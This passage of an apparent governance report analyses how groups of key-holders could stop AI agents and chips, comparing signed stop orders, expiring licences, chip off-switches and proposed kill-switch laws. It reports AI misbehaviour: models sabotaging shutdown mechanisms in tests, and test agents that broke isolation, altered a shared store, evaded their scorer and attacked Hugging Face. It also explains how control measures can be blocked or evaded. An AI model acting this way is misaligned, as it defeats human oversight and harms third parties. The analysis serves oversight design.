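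Critics of Arbitrum's council mostly feared future abuse, but World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency venture associated with the Trump family, was criticized for a freeze it had already made. In September 2025 it blocked a wallet belonging to Justin Sun, one of its own investors. Elem and Talmon list the freeze at $107 million. Sun publicly called it unreasonable, while the company said it used such powers to protect users. A year later the company froze about $27 million of its currency after the Binance theft, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. Speed was an advantage in the second case, but in the first it meant that Sun had no chance to object before he lost access to his tokens.

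### From one ledger to many machines

Blockchain networks are easier to stop than most other systems. Their computers all keep the same ledger and follow the same rules, so a pause that the rules recognise takes effect on all of them. The ledger also enforces expiry dates and single-use limits, which the holders can't quietly ignore. AI agents run on machines with different owners. Each machine would have to record which pauses it had received and when they ended, and its owner could change that record. An agent copied to a computer outside the group's reach would be more like the stolen bitcoin, which no council or company could freeze.

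Even on a shared ledger, a stop can miss something the attacker arranged beforehand. In November 2025 the company behind the Sonic blockchain froze an attacker's addresses within two hours, but he had already signed approvals that let another address move the coins, and 78.5% of the money was lost. A stop order would similarly miss a password or an unfinished task that an AI agent had already passed to another program.

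Resuming is also simpler on a ledger, because a frozen balance is the same when the pause ends. An agent that restarts after 11 days may act on old prices or repeat a payment, and it may have missed a deadline. Someone therefore has to check its unfinished work before it restarts, so an automatic restart is riskier for an agent than for Lido's withdrawals.

The blockchain record supports keeping a stop narrow. In December 2025, Flow's operators halted the whole network after an attacker created counterfeit tokens, but then restricted only 1,060 accounts, fewer than one in 10,000, so that everyone else could carry on. Across the 52 cases, Elem and Talmon found that stops aimed at particular accounts or functions worked at least as well as broader ones, with a median time of 90 minutes compared with 114. For an AI agent, a narrow stop might block its payments while leaving the reactor's cooling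 under control.

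## Stop orders compared with permissions that expire

A group of key-holders can control a machine by sending a stop order, which is a signed message that makes it stop, or by issuing expiring permissions, which are signed messages that let it run for a limited time. If no message arrives, a machine controlled by stop orders keeps running, while one that needs permission stops when its current permission expires. Blockchain councils mostly use stop orders, while the expiring signatures on the DNS root work like expiring permissions.

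### Refusing to renew as a delayed stop order

Suppose seven holders control a machine and five of them must sign each new licence. If any three refuse, only four can sign, and the machine stops when its current licence expires. A three-of-seven stop order would also let any three holders halt the machine, but without waiting for the licence to expire. In general, if r of n holders must sign a renewal, any n − r + 1 can halt the machine by doing nothing.

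A high signing threshold makes an AI agent harder to stop when the signatures are for a stop order, but easier to stop when they are for renewing a permission that expires. If all seven keyholders must sign every renewal, any one of them can stop the agent by withholding a signature, whereas if any one of them can renew, all seven must agree to let the permission expire.

The two rules are equivalent only when every holder makes a deliberate choice. A sleeping holder effectively votes to continue under a stop order and to halt under a renewal rule. If each holder has a 20% chance of being unreachable, as before, a five-of-seven renewal fails 15% of the time and halts a machine that everyone may have wanted to keep running. A three-of-seven stop order fails 0.5% of the time, but each failure leaves a dangerous machine running.

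A renewal rule also fixes the threshold for restarting, because a machine with a lapsed licence needs five signatures to run again. In the last section, the other holders could undo a wrongful pause only if r ≤ n − h, where h is the number of holders needed to pause. Under a renewal rule, h = n − r + 1, which leaves r − 1 other holders, one too few to restart the machine. Whatever threshold the group chooses, holders who can halt the machine by refusing to sign can also keep it off. With stop orders, the group can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for restarting.

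Theft and loss of the key also have opposite effects under the two designs.

| What goes wrong | Stop order | Expiring permission |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy enough shares to sign | They can stop the machine at will | They can keep it running after the holders refuse |
| The holders lose too many shares to sign | Nobody can stop it | It stops, and nobody can restart it |
| The owner blocks incoming messages | It keeps running | It stops when the licence ends |

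### Licences of an hour, a day and 90 days

If an emergency arises at a random moment, the current licence has half its term left on average. The table assumes that the holders renew each licence only as it expires and notice the danger before they next sign.

| Licence term | Average wait for a halt | Longest wait | Renewals per year | Chance that a six-hour outage stops the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
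| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 8,760 | 100% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 365 | 25% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 4 | 0.3% |

In the earlier example, collecting three signatures on a stop order took 15 minutes on average. An hourly licence takes an average of 30 minutes to halt a machine, and a daily one takes 12 hours. A 90-day licence is no use in an emergency, though it would eventually disable a stolen machine.

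Holders can protect the machine against outages by renewing its licence early. If they issue a new one-day licence every 12 hours, the machine always has at least 12 hours left, so it can keep running through any shorter outage. But refusing to renew then also takes at least 12 hours to stop it. The longest outage a machine is sure to survive always equals the shortest time in which a refusal can stop it.

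People can't reliably sign every hour. If holders take 30 minutes on average to reply and have an hour for each renewal, 5.7% of renewals will lack a fifth signature at the deadline, causing about 500 accidental stops a year. With a day's notice, slow replies would almost never cause one.

Hourly licences would need software that signs automatically unless a holder intervenes. But then the machine keeps running if the holder isn't paying attention, just as it does in a system that relies on stop orders. The licences' remaining advantage is that the machine stops if the signing software fails or loses its connection.

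### Petrie's switches inside the chip

A stop order has to reach the machine, and the machine's owner controls the connection. A smuggled AI chip might be in an unknown building, with no internet access and shielding that blocks radio signals. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that expiring permissions are the only reliable way to switch such a chip off remotely.

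Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Every block controls a minor but necessary part of the chip's work, such as a switch that sends data left or right. It does this work only while it has permission, which it gets as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and does no work.
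2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce to make its request unique. Unlike the nonces in FROST, this one isn't secret.
3. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks, and the owner sends them to the authoriser, the body that decides whether the chip may run.
4. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for each nonce, and the owner passes the licences back to the chip.
5. Each block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. It also checks that the licence matches its nonce, so an old licence won't work.
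6. If both checks succeed, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops until it receives another licence.

The large number of blocks is the main defence against tampering. An attacker can sometimes get past a single check by disturbing the chip's voltage or editing a circuit with an ion beam. Here, the attacker would have to succeed thousands of times on every chip without damaging the ordinary circuits beside the blocks. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

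Because the allowance counts operations, not hours, a licence that lasts a day at full speed lasts two days at half speed. An owner who expects a refusal can stretch the last licence this way, but can't get more work out of it. A power cut wipes out the allowance, and the chip can't restart until the authoriser replies.

Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that the authoriser has time to restore a broken connection or send licences by satellite or courier. If the signing key were destroyed, the chips would stop permanently. ICANN moved resolvers to a new key, but the authoriser could do the same for the chips only if the designers had built in a spare. Petrie therefore suggests backing up the key in several places, and using a quorum of independent parties to make theft harder.

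The quorum couldn't consider each licence individually. Petrie's example has a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. The holders would have to approve a list of chips and leave the signing to computers, and anyone who controlled those computers could license chips that the holders had refused.

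Petrie's paper describes a design, not a working chip. Building it would take years and need help from the leading chip designers. New chips would then have to replace the old ones. A fault in the blocks could also shut out legitimate users. Data centres that stay off the internet for security may object to sending out about ten kilobytes of random-looking numbers with each request, since a spy could hide stolen data among them.

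### The earlier plan for a firmware update

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simpler form of "offline licensing" that might have worked on chips companies already owned. It puts the check in the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it. Each licence names one chip, has a serial number, and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The chip checks the regulator's signature, records the serial number so that nobody can reuse the licence, and counts down the cycles until it halts. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last nearly seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

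Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and that a firmware update could bring the system to existing chips within a year. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a related commercial product that was already on sale, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences before using certain processor functions.

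Firmware is quicker to deploy than new circuits but easier to defeat, because an attacker with the right equipment has far fewer checks to get past. Owners could also save up licences and keep running their chips after the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before granting more.

Petrie also suggests that several regulators, perhaps two thirds of an approved group, should sign each licence, so that one leaked key isn't enough to forge it. But the chip's manufacturer signs the firmware, and anyone with the manufacturer's key could release a version that skips the licence check. Wu and colleagues' method would therefore count the manufacturer alone as a sufficient group to keep the chips running, however many regulators refused to sign.

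### Sharing the licence among governments

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) applies shared control to the start of a large training run, in which a developer uses thousands of chips to create a model. The chips would start the run only after every party had signed. The parties could include government regulators, independent auditors and an international body. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think only extreme risks might justify it.

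They also worry that multiparty control, while it keeps a single developer from taking a dangerous step alone, could give enormous power to every party with a veto, and that vetoes can block useful work too. If all seven parties have to sign each renewal, any one of them can stop the run. With the earlier 5% risk for each party, there is a 30% chance per year that an attacker controls at least one of them. The parties also need to know enough about the run to judge it, which may mean seeing the developer's secrets.

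A signature at the start doesn't help if the danger appears partway through. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes models that need new licences almost continuously, so that a "governor", a remote body that grants permission, can turn a model off by withholding the next licence. Aguirre adds that the system could require signatures from N of M governors, which is a k-of-n rule.

Petrie and colleagues consider licences that need a signature from any one of a set of governments, from a majority, or from all of them. With seven governments, stopping a chip would require all seven to withhold their signatures under the first rule, four under the second and one under the third. The first rule protects an owner from hostile governments but lets a single friendly government keep a dangerous system running.

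They also suggest limiting what a refusal can do. Under a "baseline ruleset", a chip without a licence could still do some kinds of work, such as running in a small cluster or using a model that the authorities had already approved. An expired licence would then stop only the riskiest work. But nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction, so a loophole in the baseline might stay open for as long as the chip lasts.

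Under the proposal, the guarantee processor, a second chip that enforces the rules, would also require a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. The authorities could shorten the interval in a crisis, but that change would have to arrive in an update, which an unwilling owner could put off until the old deadline.

### What exists so far

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, reports that multiparty control of training runs had no prototype in April 2026. Ansari puts it in the lowest of four grades of readiness and lists an unresponsive signatory among the unsolved problems. A five-of-seven rule partly solves that problem, since two signatories can be missing. Off-switches in chips are one grade higher, which means they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that the chips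 would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. On that estimate, a project that began in 2026 would have its full effect in the early 2030s.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include offline licensing in their plan for a global "Compute Pause Button", but they concede that some of its mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips without any licence check will also remain in use for a long time.

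The European and American training rules in Ansari's review cover reporting and safety duties, not stop switches. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. A 2023 US executive order required reports on large training runs until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Both rules relied on the developers' own figures.

In the latest technical work, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and colleagues favour slowing a chip over stopping it. They tested ways to restrict the memory system of a simulated Nvidia A100. Cutting one resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced speed by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. They argue that operators can match the slowdown to an uncertain threat and disrupt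 other work on the chip less than a full shutdown would.

The owner can block an outside command to slow down, just as they can block a stop order. Designers could avoid this by making the machine slow down when its licence expires. A late renewal would then slow the machine instead of stopping it, which would make short licences less risky.

### Nuclear locks and the "always/never" demand

Sastry and colleagues compare multiparty control with permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until authorised people unlock it. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, starting with weapons in Europe. American weapons designers call their aim "always/never", meaning that the weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and never otherwise.

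A code lock on a nuclear weapon makes unauthorised use harder, but a lost code or a broken connection could prevent authorised use. During the Cold War the US Navy did not put these locks on its submarine missiles, because a crew cut off from its commanders might never receive the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

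A system for halting machines faces a similar conflict, since it should always work when the holders decide to halt and never otherwise. Permissions that expire are more reliable when the holders want a halt, because the owner can't prevent it by blocking messages. With stop orders, unintended halts are less likely, because the machine keeps running if a message is lost or a holder is missing.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is less helpful for judging the harm a missing code would do. A nuclear weapon can stay locked for decades and still deter an enemy, but a hospital's scheduling system has to work every day, and patients would suffer each time a licence arrived late.

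### Matching the design to the hazard

Expiring permissions suit work that can wait and machines that may leave the holders' reach. Large training runs can wait because developers save their progress regularly and can resume from the last saved copy. A needless halt wastes time and money, but a stolen cluster of chips that never received a stop order could run for months. Expiring permissions also protect against the loss of holders. If a war cuts off three of the seven holders, a machine that needs five signatures stops when its permission expires, without anyone acting.

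Licences that expire make machines depend on the body that issues them. A cyberattack on that body, or a political deadlock within it, could stop every licensed machine at about the same time, including the harmless ones. A government with enough votes could also threaten to withhold licences from another country. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that gives one party such leverage, and notes that nobody has yet designed a shared version in detail.

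The choice between a stop order and a licence that expires depends on how much harm a needless stop does. As a rough estimate, suppose a machine becomes dangerous once in a hundred years, and its owner would block a stop order in one of every ten such cases. A licence would then prevent one disaster in a thousand years. If the licensing body failed once every five years, the machine would also suffer 200 needless stops in that time. The licence is worthwhile only if the disaster would be more than 200 times as bad as a needless stop.

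A training run that could produce a very dangerous model might pass that test. The chemical reactor from the last section probably wouldn't, so a stop order with a handover to a trained operator suits it better, if the owner has good reason to obey the order.

A group can use both designs on the same machine. A three-of-seven stop order would take about 15 minutes on average if the message got through. If the owner blocked the message, a week-long licence would still halt the machine when it expired. Renewing the licence a few days early would keep it from lapsing during most outages. The two designs should have separate keys with different holders. Then, if the stop key is lost, the licence holders can still halt the machine by refusing to renew, and if someone steals the licence key, the other group can still send a stop order.

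## Applying shared authority to the stopping of AI agents

An AI agent combines a model, which produces instructions, with an ordinary program, which carries them out. As Perez explains, when someone asks a model to send an email, the model produces only a request, and the program sends the email from an account it can use. The model, the program and the email account often run on different companies' servers, so anyone who wants to stop the agent has to instruct several companies, each of which needs to know that the order is genuine.

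### The fields of a stop order

Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent starts ordering thousands of items nobody asked for, and a group of key-holders decides to stop it. Their stop order could have eight fields.

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Every agent running under the retailer's account | Stopping other customers' agents |
| Scope | Purchases and payments, but not stock reports | Stopping harmless work |
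| Action | Refuse new purchases and cancel unfinished ones | Each company guessing what to do |
| Evidence digest | A hash of the file the holders examined | Someone swapping the evidence afterwards |
| Sequence number | 212 | Reuse of an old order |
| Start | 14:05 UTC | Companies acting one after another, which gives the agent time to switch between them |
| Expiry | 16:05 UTC | An attacker saving the order for later, or a stop that nobody remembers to lift |
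| Safe state | Staff take over open purchases, and the logs stay intact | Half-finished transactions and lost evidence |

The holders sign all eight fields together, using a threshold signature such as FROST, so nobody can change the target or the expiry afterwards.

A receiver stores the highest sequence number it has accepted and rejects any order with a lower one. If the holders lift the stop at 15:00 with order 213, nobody can reinstate it by resending order 212, even though that order still has a valid signature and does not expire until 16:00.

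The start and expiry times are weaker protection because the receiver's owner controls its clock. If the owner sets the clock a day ahead, the receiver will treat every two-hour order as expired. The holders would notice only if each receiver had to reply and somebody then checked that the agent had stopped.

A court can later use the evidence digest to check that the file the holders produce is the one they signed for, but the digest doesn't show that the evidence was true or that anyone read it.

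The safe state is the hardest field to fill in during an emergency. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but it doesn't define one. Perez recommends that every company involved in an agent agree on an interruption plan before the agent starts work. The holders could then refer to the plan instead of inventing a procedure. He also recommends that each order set conditions for resuming and name who may certify that the operator has met them.

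### What keeps running when only one company obeys

| Who obeys | What they do | What can still run |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Stops answering the agent's requests | The program can finish instructions it already has, or switch to another model |
| Credential issuer | Cancels the passwords and digital keys the agent uses | Services that don't check again after letting the agent in |
| Operator of a tool or API (an interface through which programs use a service) | Refuses the agent's requests | The agent can try another tool or another route |
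| Operator of the agent's runtime, the server where its program runs | Shuts the program down | Someone can start it again elsewhere |
| Chip operator | Stops the processors | Copies on other chips, and tasks the agent has already handed over |

None of these measures reverses what the agent has already done, such as sending emails or placing orders with suppliers. Cutting the power can also corrupt the logs that investigators need.

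Suppose five companies control parts of an agent, and each independently carries out a valid stop order in time nine times out of ten. The order would fail once in 100,000 cases if any one company could stop the whole agent, but in 41% of cases if all five had to act. An agent that can easily switch between models and tools is closer to the second situation, and adding or removing key-holders wouldn't change that.

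Perez argues for several stopping sites on this basis. He wants the law to require each company that controls a site to keep a working way to stop the agent and to use it when ordered. An agency would also have emergency power over the companies that supply the infrastructure. Because some AI models have sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in tests, he argues that the controls must be beyond the agent's reach.

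Current law is a long way from this. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None provides for a halt at several sites at once, and none in force covers the servers where agents' programs run, the chips or the power supply. The EU's AI Act can also move the duty to the wrong company, because a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties even if the original company still runs the underlying model.

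Having several sites also creates problems. A single authority over all of them would have to keep in touch with every company, put their actions in the right order and check the results. Splitting the job among several agencies makes coordination harder still. And the more people who can send stop orders, the more people an impostor can pretend to be. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A signature check would have caught the impersonation, provided the agent or its server knew whose key to trust.

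### Why open networks of agents have no agreed trust anchor

Nearly all internet resolvers rely on the same DNS root, so its operators were the obvious people to supply a trust anchor. AI agents have no common root, since two companies' agents may exchange messages without sharing a model, a cloud provider or a government.

Existing protocols don't fill this gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol, which lets agents communicate with each other. These and the related login systems can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority. A supplier's website could therefore recognise the retailer's agent but would have no reason to obey a stop order from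 a group of strangers.

Blycha and colleagues propose registering AI systems and tying each one to an identified person or company. Receivers could use such a registry to look up whose stop orders to accept. But whoever ran the registry could decide whose key counted, which would give them something close to root halt authority. The paper lists how to govern the registry as an open question.

Contracts are a quicker route. A cloud company could require its customers to accept stop orders signed with a particular key, and cut off those who ignored them. This would cover most businesses that rent their computing power, but not operators who download a model and run it on their own machines. They can delete the holders' public key or never install it. A customer who expects a stop from one model provider can also arrange to switch to another.

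The response to the Conficker worm in 2008 shows the limits of voluntary cooperation. ICANN brought together antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers to contain the worm, which was spreading around the world. One participant later said that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything", because members would have quit. Those companies all wanted the worm gone, but an operator whose AI agents earn money may not want them stopped.

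### How often people have stopped harmful AI systems

Perez also examined 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm. He set aside 187 in which AI played only an incidental part. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nobody and nothing interrupted the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing a product after the damage was complete did not count as an interruption.

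Institutions stopped the system in most of the other 241 cases. Companies withdrew their own systems 76 times, government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the closest thing to a literal kill switch, accounted for only 32.

Perez then asked what had been missing in the 972 cases without a stop. In 340, someone could have stopped the system but didn't, which amounts to paralysis. Of the rest, 506 lacked a legal power to stop it and 126 lacked a technical means.

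| Kind of case | Missing element was legal | Missing element was technical |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 92% | 8% |
| Harm to society | 90% | 10% |
| Informational harm, such as deepfakes | 83% | 17% |
| Physical harm | 20% | 80% |
| Systems that act autonomously | 14% | 86% |

The last row is based on only 35 cases, 30 of them technical. Of those 30, fifteen involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents. The figure therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to stop a car or a robot in time, and it is weak evidence about the purchasing agent.

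Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding independently. They agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been possible. Perez settled their disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance and decided the disputed cases about autonomous systems and physical harm himself. He also checked 24 difficult or important cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The split between legal and technical causes also depends on a rule that counts deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. A reader who thinks the main problem is that no software can reliably detect such content would classify many of those cases as technical.

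The database contains reported harms, so it is less likely to include stops that prevented harm, and it would include almost no needless stops. The study therefore can't show whether capture is rarer than paralysis, but it does suggest where shared keys would help least. A k-of-n rule doesn't create a legal power or a switch where none exists. In the 340 cases where somebody failed to use an available stop, requiring more signatures would only have made a stop less likely.

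### Signed decisions after an agent has halted

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a design in which software measures how far an agent's behaviour has drifted from a baseline fixed at the start. If the drift stays above a limit for long enough, the agent halts. The system may not reset its own baseline to clear the alarm. After a halt, a named person has to decide whether to resume, refuse or recalibrate.

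Fernandez calls the record of this decision an Accountability Proof Block. The system supplies the evidence, including the time, the amount of drift, the cause of the halt and a hash of the agent's activity log. The person adds a decision, the reasons for it and its scope. An Ed25519 signature then covers both parts, so the system can't invent the person's approval and the person can't secretly alter the evidence.

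For important decisions, at least k of n registered people must sign the same record. Each person uses a separate key, which makes this a multi-signature scheme. Fernandez tested this with three simulated people and a threshold of two. In 1,000 attempts, an attacker with one genuine key submitted a forged second signature. In another 1,000, the attacker submitted the same person's signature twice. The software rejected all 2,000 attempts.

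These attempts test whether the software checks signatures and counts signers correctly. The software ran the same check each time, so 1,000 repetitions provide little more evidence than a few would.

The result doesn't cover an attacker who steals two keys, because signatures made with them would pass verification. Fernandez says his design doesn't protect against stolen keys. Signers can also be deceived, because their evidence comes from the system that has just malfunctioned. If an attacker controls that system, people may sign an accurate record of false evidence, much as Bybit's signers trusted a false screen.

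The experiments did not involve human decision-makers or any company's working agents. In a separate simulation of 10,000 steps, the agent halted 3,812 times. Automatic recovery handled 2,012 of these halts, and a fixed rule standing in for a person decided the other 1,800, approving all of them under the default settings. A person who had to sign 1,800 requests would probably stop reading them, and the records would then show who was responsible for each decision but not whether that person had thought about it.

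Two of Fernandez's smaller tests apply to stop orders. When the software checked only the time on a record, it accepted the same record 1,000 times, but it accepted the record only once when it also remembered each record's identification number. The software also refused any record whose time differed from its own clock by more than five minutes. That limit is sensible for a restart, which can wait while someone corrects the clock, but a stop order needs a wider margin because refusing a genuine one leaves a dangerous agent running.

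### How many officials should have to agree

The U.S. *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let one person, the Secretary of Homeland Security, order a stop. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their consent. The order could require a company to take action proportionate to the incident, from suspending one account to shutting the system down.

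The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to keep ready the means to stop the system. A company that received an order would also have to preserve the model and its operating data, warn users as far as practicable and confirm compliance. The Secretary would check compliance by audit or inspection, and could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed.

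The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for resuming.

Under the earlier assumptions, a single official has a 5% chance per year of being compromised and a 20% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If any two of the three officials could order a stop, the risk of capture would fall to 0.7% and the risk of paralysis to 10%. But all three officials answer to the same president, so one instruction could produce all three signatures. A judge on call, or the head of an independent testing body, would be a better check on political misuse.

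One argument against a quorum is that it makes blame harder to assign. If one Secretary signs, Congress and the courts know whom to question, whereas three officials can each say that they relied on the other two. A time limit might also protect companies better than a second signature. If the Secretary's order lapsed after two days unless an independent person renewed it, the government could still act quickly, and a wrongful order would do less damage while the company waited for a court to rule.

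Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, according to the record of the U.S. Congress. Perez reports that it had one co-sponsor and had gone to a House subcommittee by early October. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

Other measures put the decision in different hands, which changes the argument for a quorum.

| Measure | Status | Who can order a stop | For several signatures | Against |
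|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Before a House subcommittee in early October 2026 | One Secretary, after consulting two officials | Makes political misuse harder if the signers are independent | Slows the order and spreads the blame |
| California's S.B. 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | The developer, for its own models | Outside signers could act when the developer has a financial reason not to | Outsiders know less about shutting the model down safely |
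| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | In force | The head of any central government agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body | One bad or mistaken agency head is enough | Lives may depend on minutes, and the recipient can refuse with good cause |
| EU AI Act | Adopted in 2024 | The company using a high-risk system, for its own use | Could restrain a careless or malicious employee | The stop affects only that company's use, so a vote costs more than it saves |

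South Korea's law comes closest to a one-of-n rule. If twenty agencies could each order a stop, and each had an independent 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one was compromised that year would be 64%. Yet Perez doubts that the law would work in a real emergency, because it spreads the power across the whole government without a dedicated body to use it. Each agency may assume that another will act.

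California and New York require developers to report serious safety incidents, but neither state's law gives anyone the authority to stop a model. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also has no provision for stopping a system.

### A design with three layers

Stopping a purchasing agent that overspends and stopping an attack that spreads across many companies need different thresholds. The design below requires no quorum for small, local stops and more agreement for stops that affect more people.

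| Layer | Who decides | What stops | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local stop | A rule built into each company's software | One agent, account or connection | Until the operator has checked it |
| Short pause | Any two of seven holders | One operator's agents | Two hours |
| Network-wide halt | Any four of seven holders | All agents of a named kind at every participating company | One day, unless four holders sign again |

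The local rules could stop an agent that exceeds its spending limit, tries to use someone else's password or opens a connection it doesn't need. Nobody has to vote on these stops, because a false alarm usually means losing one task. Some of the technology is already on sale or close to it. Blycha and colleagues mention Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched in September 2026, which confines each agent to a closed area and can use separate hardware to isolate one that tries to leave.

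At the reply times assumed earlier, collecting the two signatures needed for a pause takes about nine minutes on average, compared with 23 minutes for the four needed for a network-wide halt.

The pause and the network-wide halt need different keys, because a threshold key has one fixed threshold. Receivers must accept the pause key only for a two-hour stop of one operator's agents. Otherwise two holders could use it to halt the whole network. Each holder should sign a pause separately, so that receivers can identify the signers and refuse another pause from the same people for a week. The network-wide halt can use FROST.

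"Operator" must mean the company that uses the agents, not the one that supplies the model. If two holders could pause a large model provider, they could cut off hundreds of millions of people, as happened when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. A stop of that size belongs in the third layer, however many companies are named in the order.

Four holders can lift a pause early, so the five who didn't sign it can lift it without the two who did. When a pause ends, the operator can again decide whether to restart the agents, but they stay off until someone at the operator has checked their unfinished work and signed a record like Fernandez's.

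### Testing the design on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not change. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, reached the open internet and tried to get around the program scoring them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

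Local stops would have helped most. A rule that shut down any agent writing to the shared store, or a firm block on outside connections, could have broken up the group before it reached the internet. Hugging Face's own defences were also a local stop, and they worked without agreement from anyone outside the company.

The two-signature pause would have been nearly useless during the attack, because the holders couldn't have filled in the target field. They might have listed the internet addresses the attack came from and asked hosting companies to cut them off. But attackers often work through other people's machines, so the order could have disconnected innocent customers and left the agents running. Once OpenAI had found the source, a pause could have kept the remaining test agents off while outsiders examined them.

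A network-wide halt would have been possible without knowing who the attacker was. It might have reached OpenAI's test servers, if they were among the participating systems, but it would have stopped huge numbers of harmless agents to end an intrusion that one company could handle. It might also have shut down the agents that the victim, Hugging Face, used to detect and stop the attack. The order would have to exempt defensive agents, which would give attackers a reason to make theirs look defensive.

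The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied either. It excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and these agents were taking part in a test. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so its drafters may not have had such a case in mind. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

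### Captured and unreachable holders

Two compromised holders could pause one operator's agents for two hours. Under the earlier assumptions, the chance that at least two of the seven are compromised is 4.4% per year. A pause could seriously harm a retailer on its busiest day, but the same pair would have to wait a week before ordering another. They couldn't order a network-wide halt, and the other five holders could lift the pause.

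Three captured holders could do more harm by refusing to sign. A network-wide halt would then need signatures from all four of the others, which take just over an hour to collect on average, the same as when three holders are asleep. The pause helps if the danger comes from one operator. Two of the four can order it after about 17 minutes on average, and the other two then have until it ends to reply. Both would reply in time in 75% of cases with a one-hour pause and in 96% with a two-hour pause, which is the reason for choosing two hours.

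If four holders are missing, the other three can't order a network-wide halt, however long they wait. They can still pause one operator, but the two who sign can't pause another for a week, and the third can't pause one alone. They would therefore be too slow to contain a danger spread across ten operators, and only local stops and permissions that expire without anyone's signature would still work against it.
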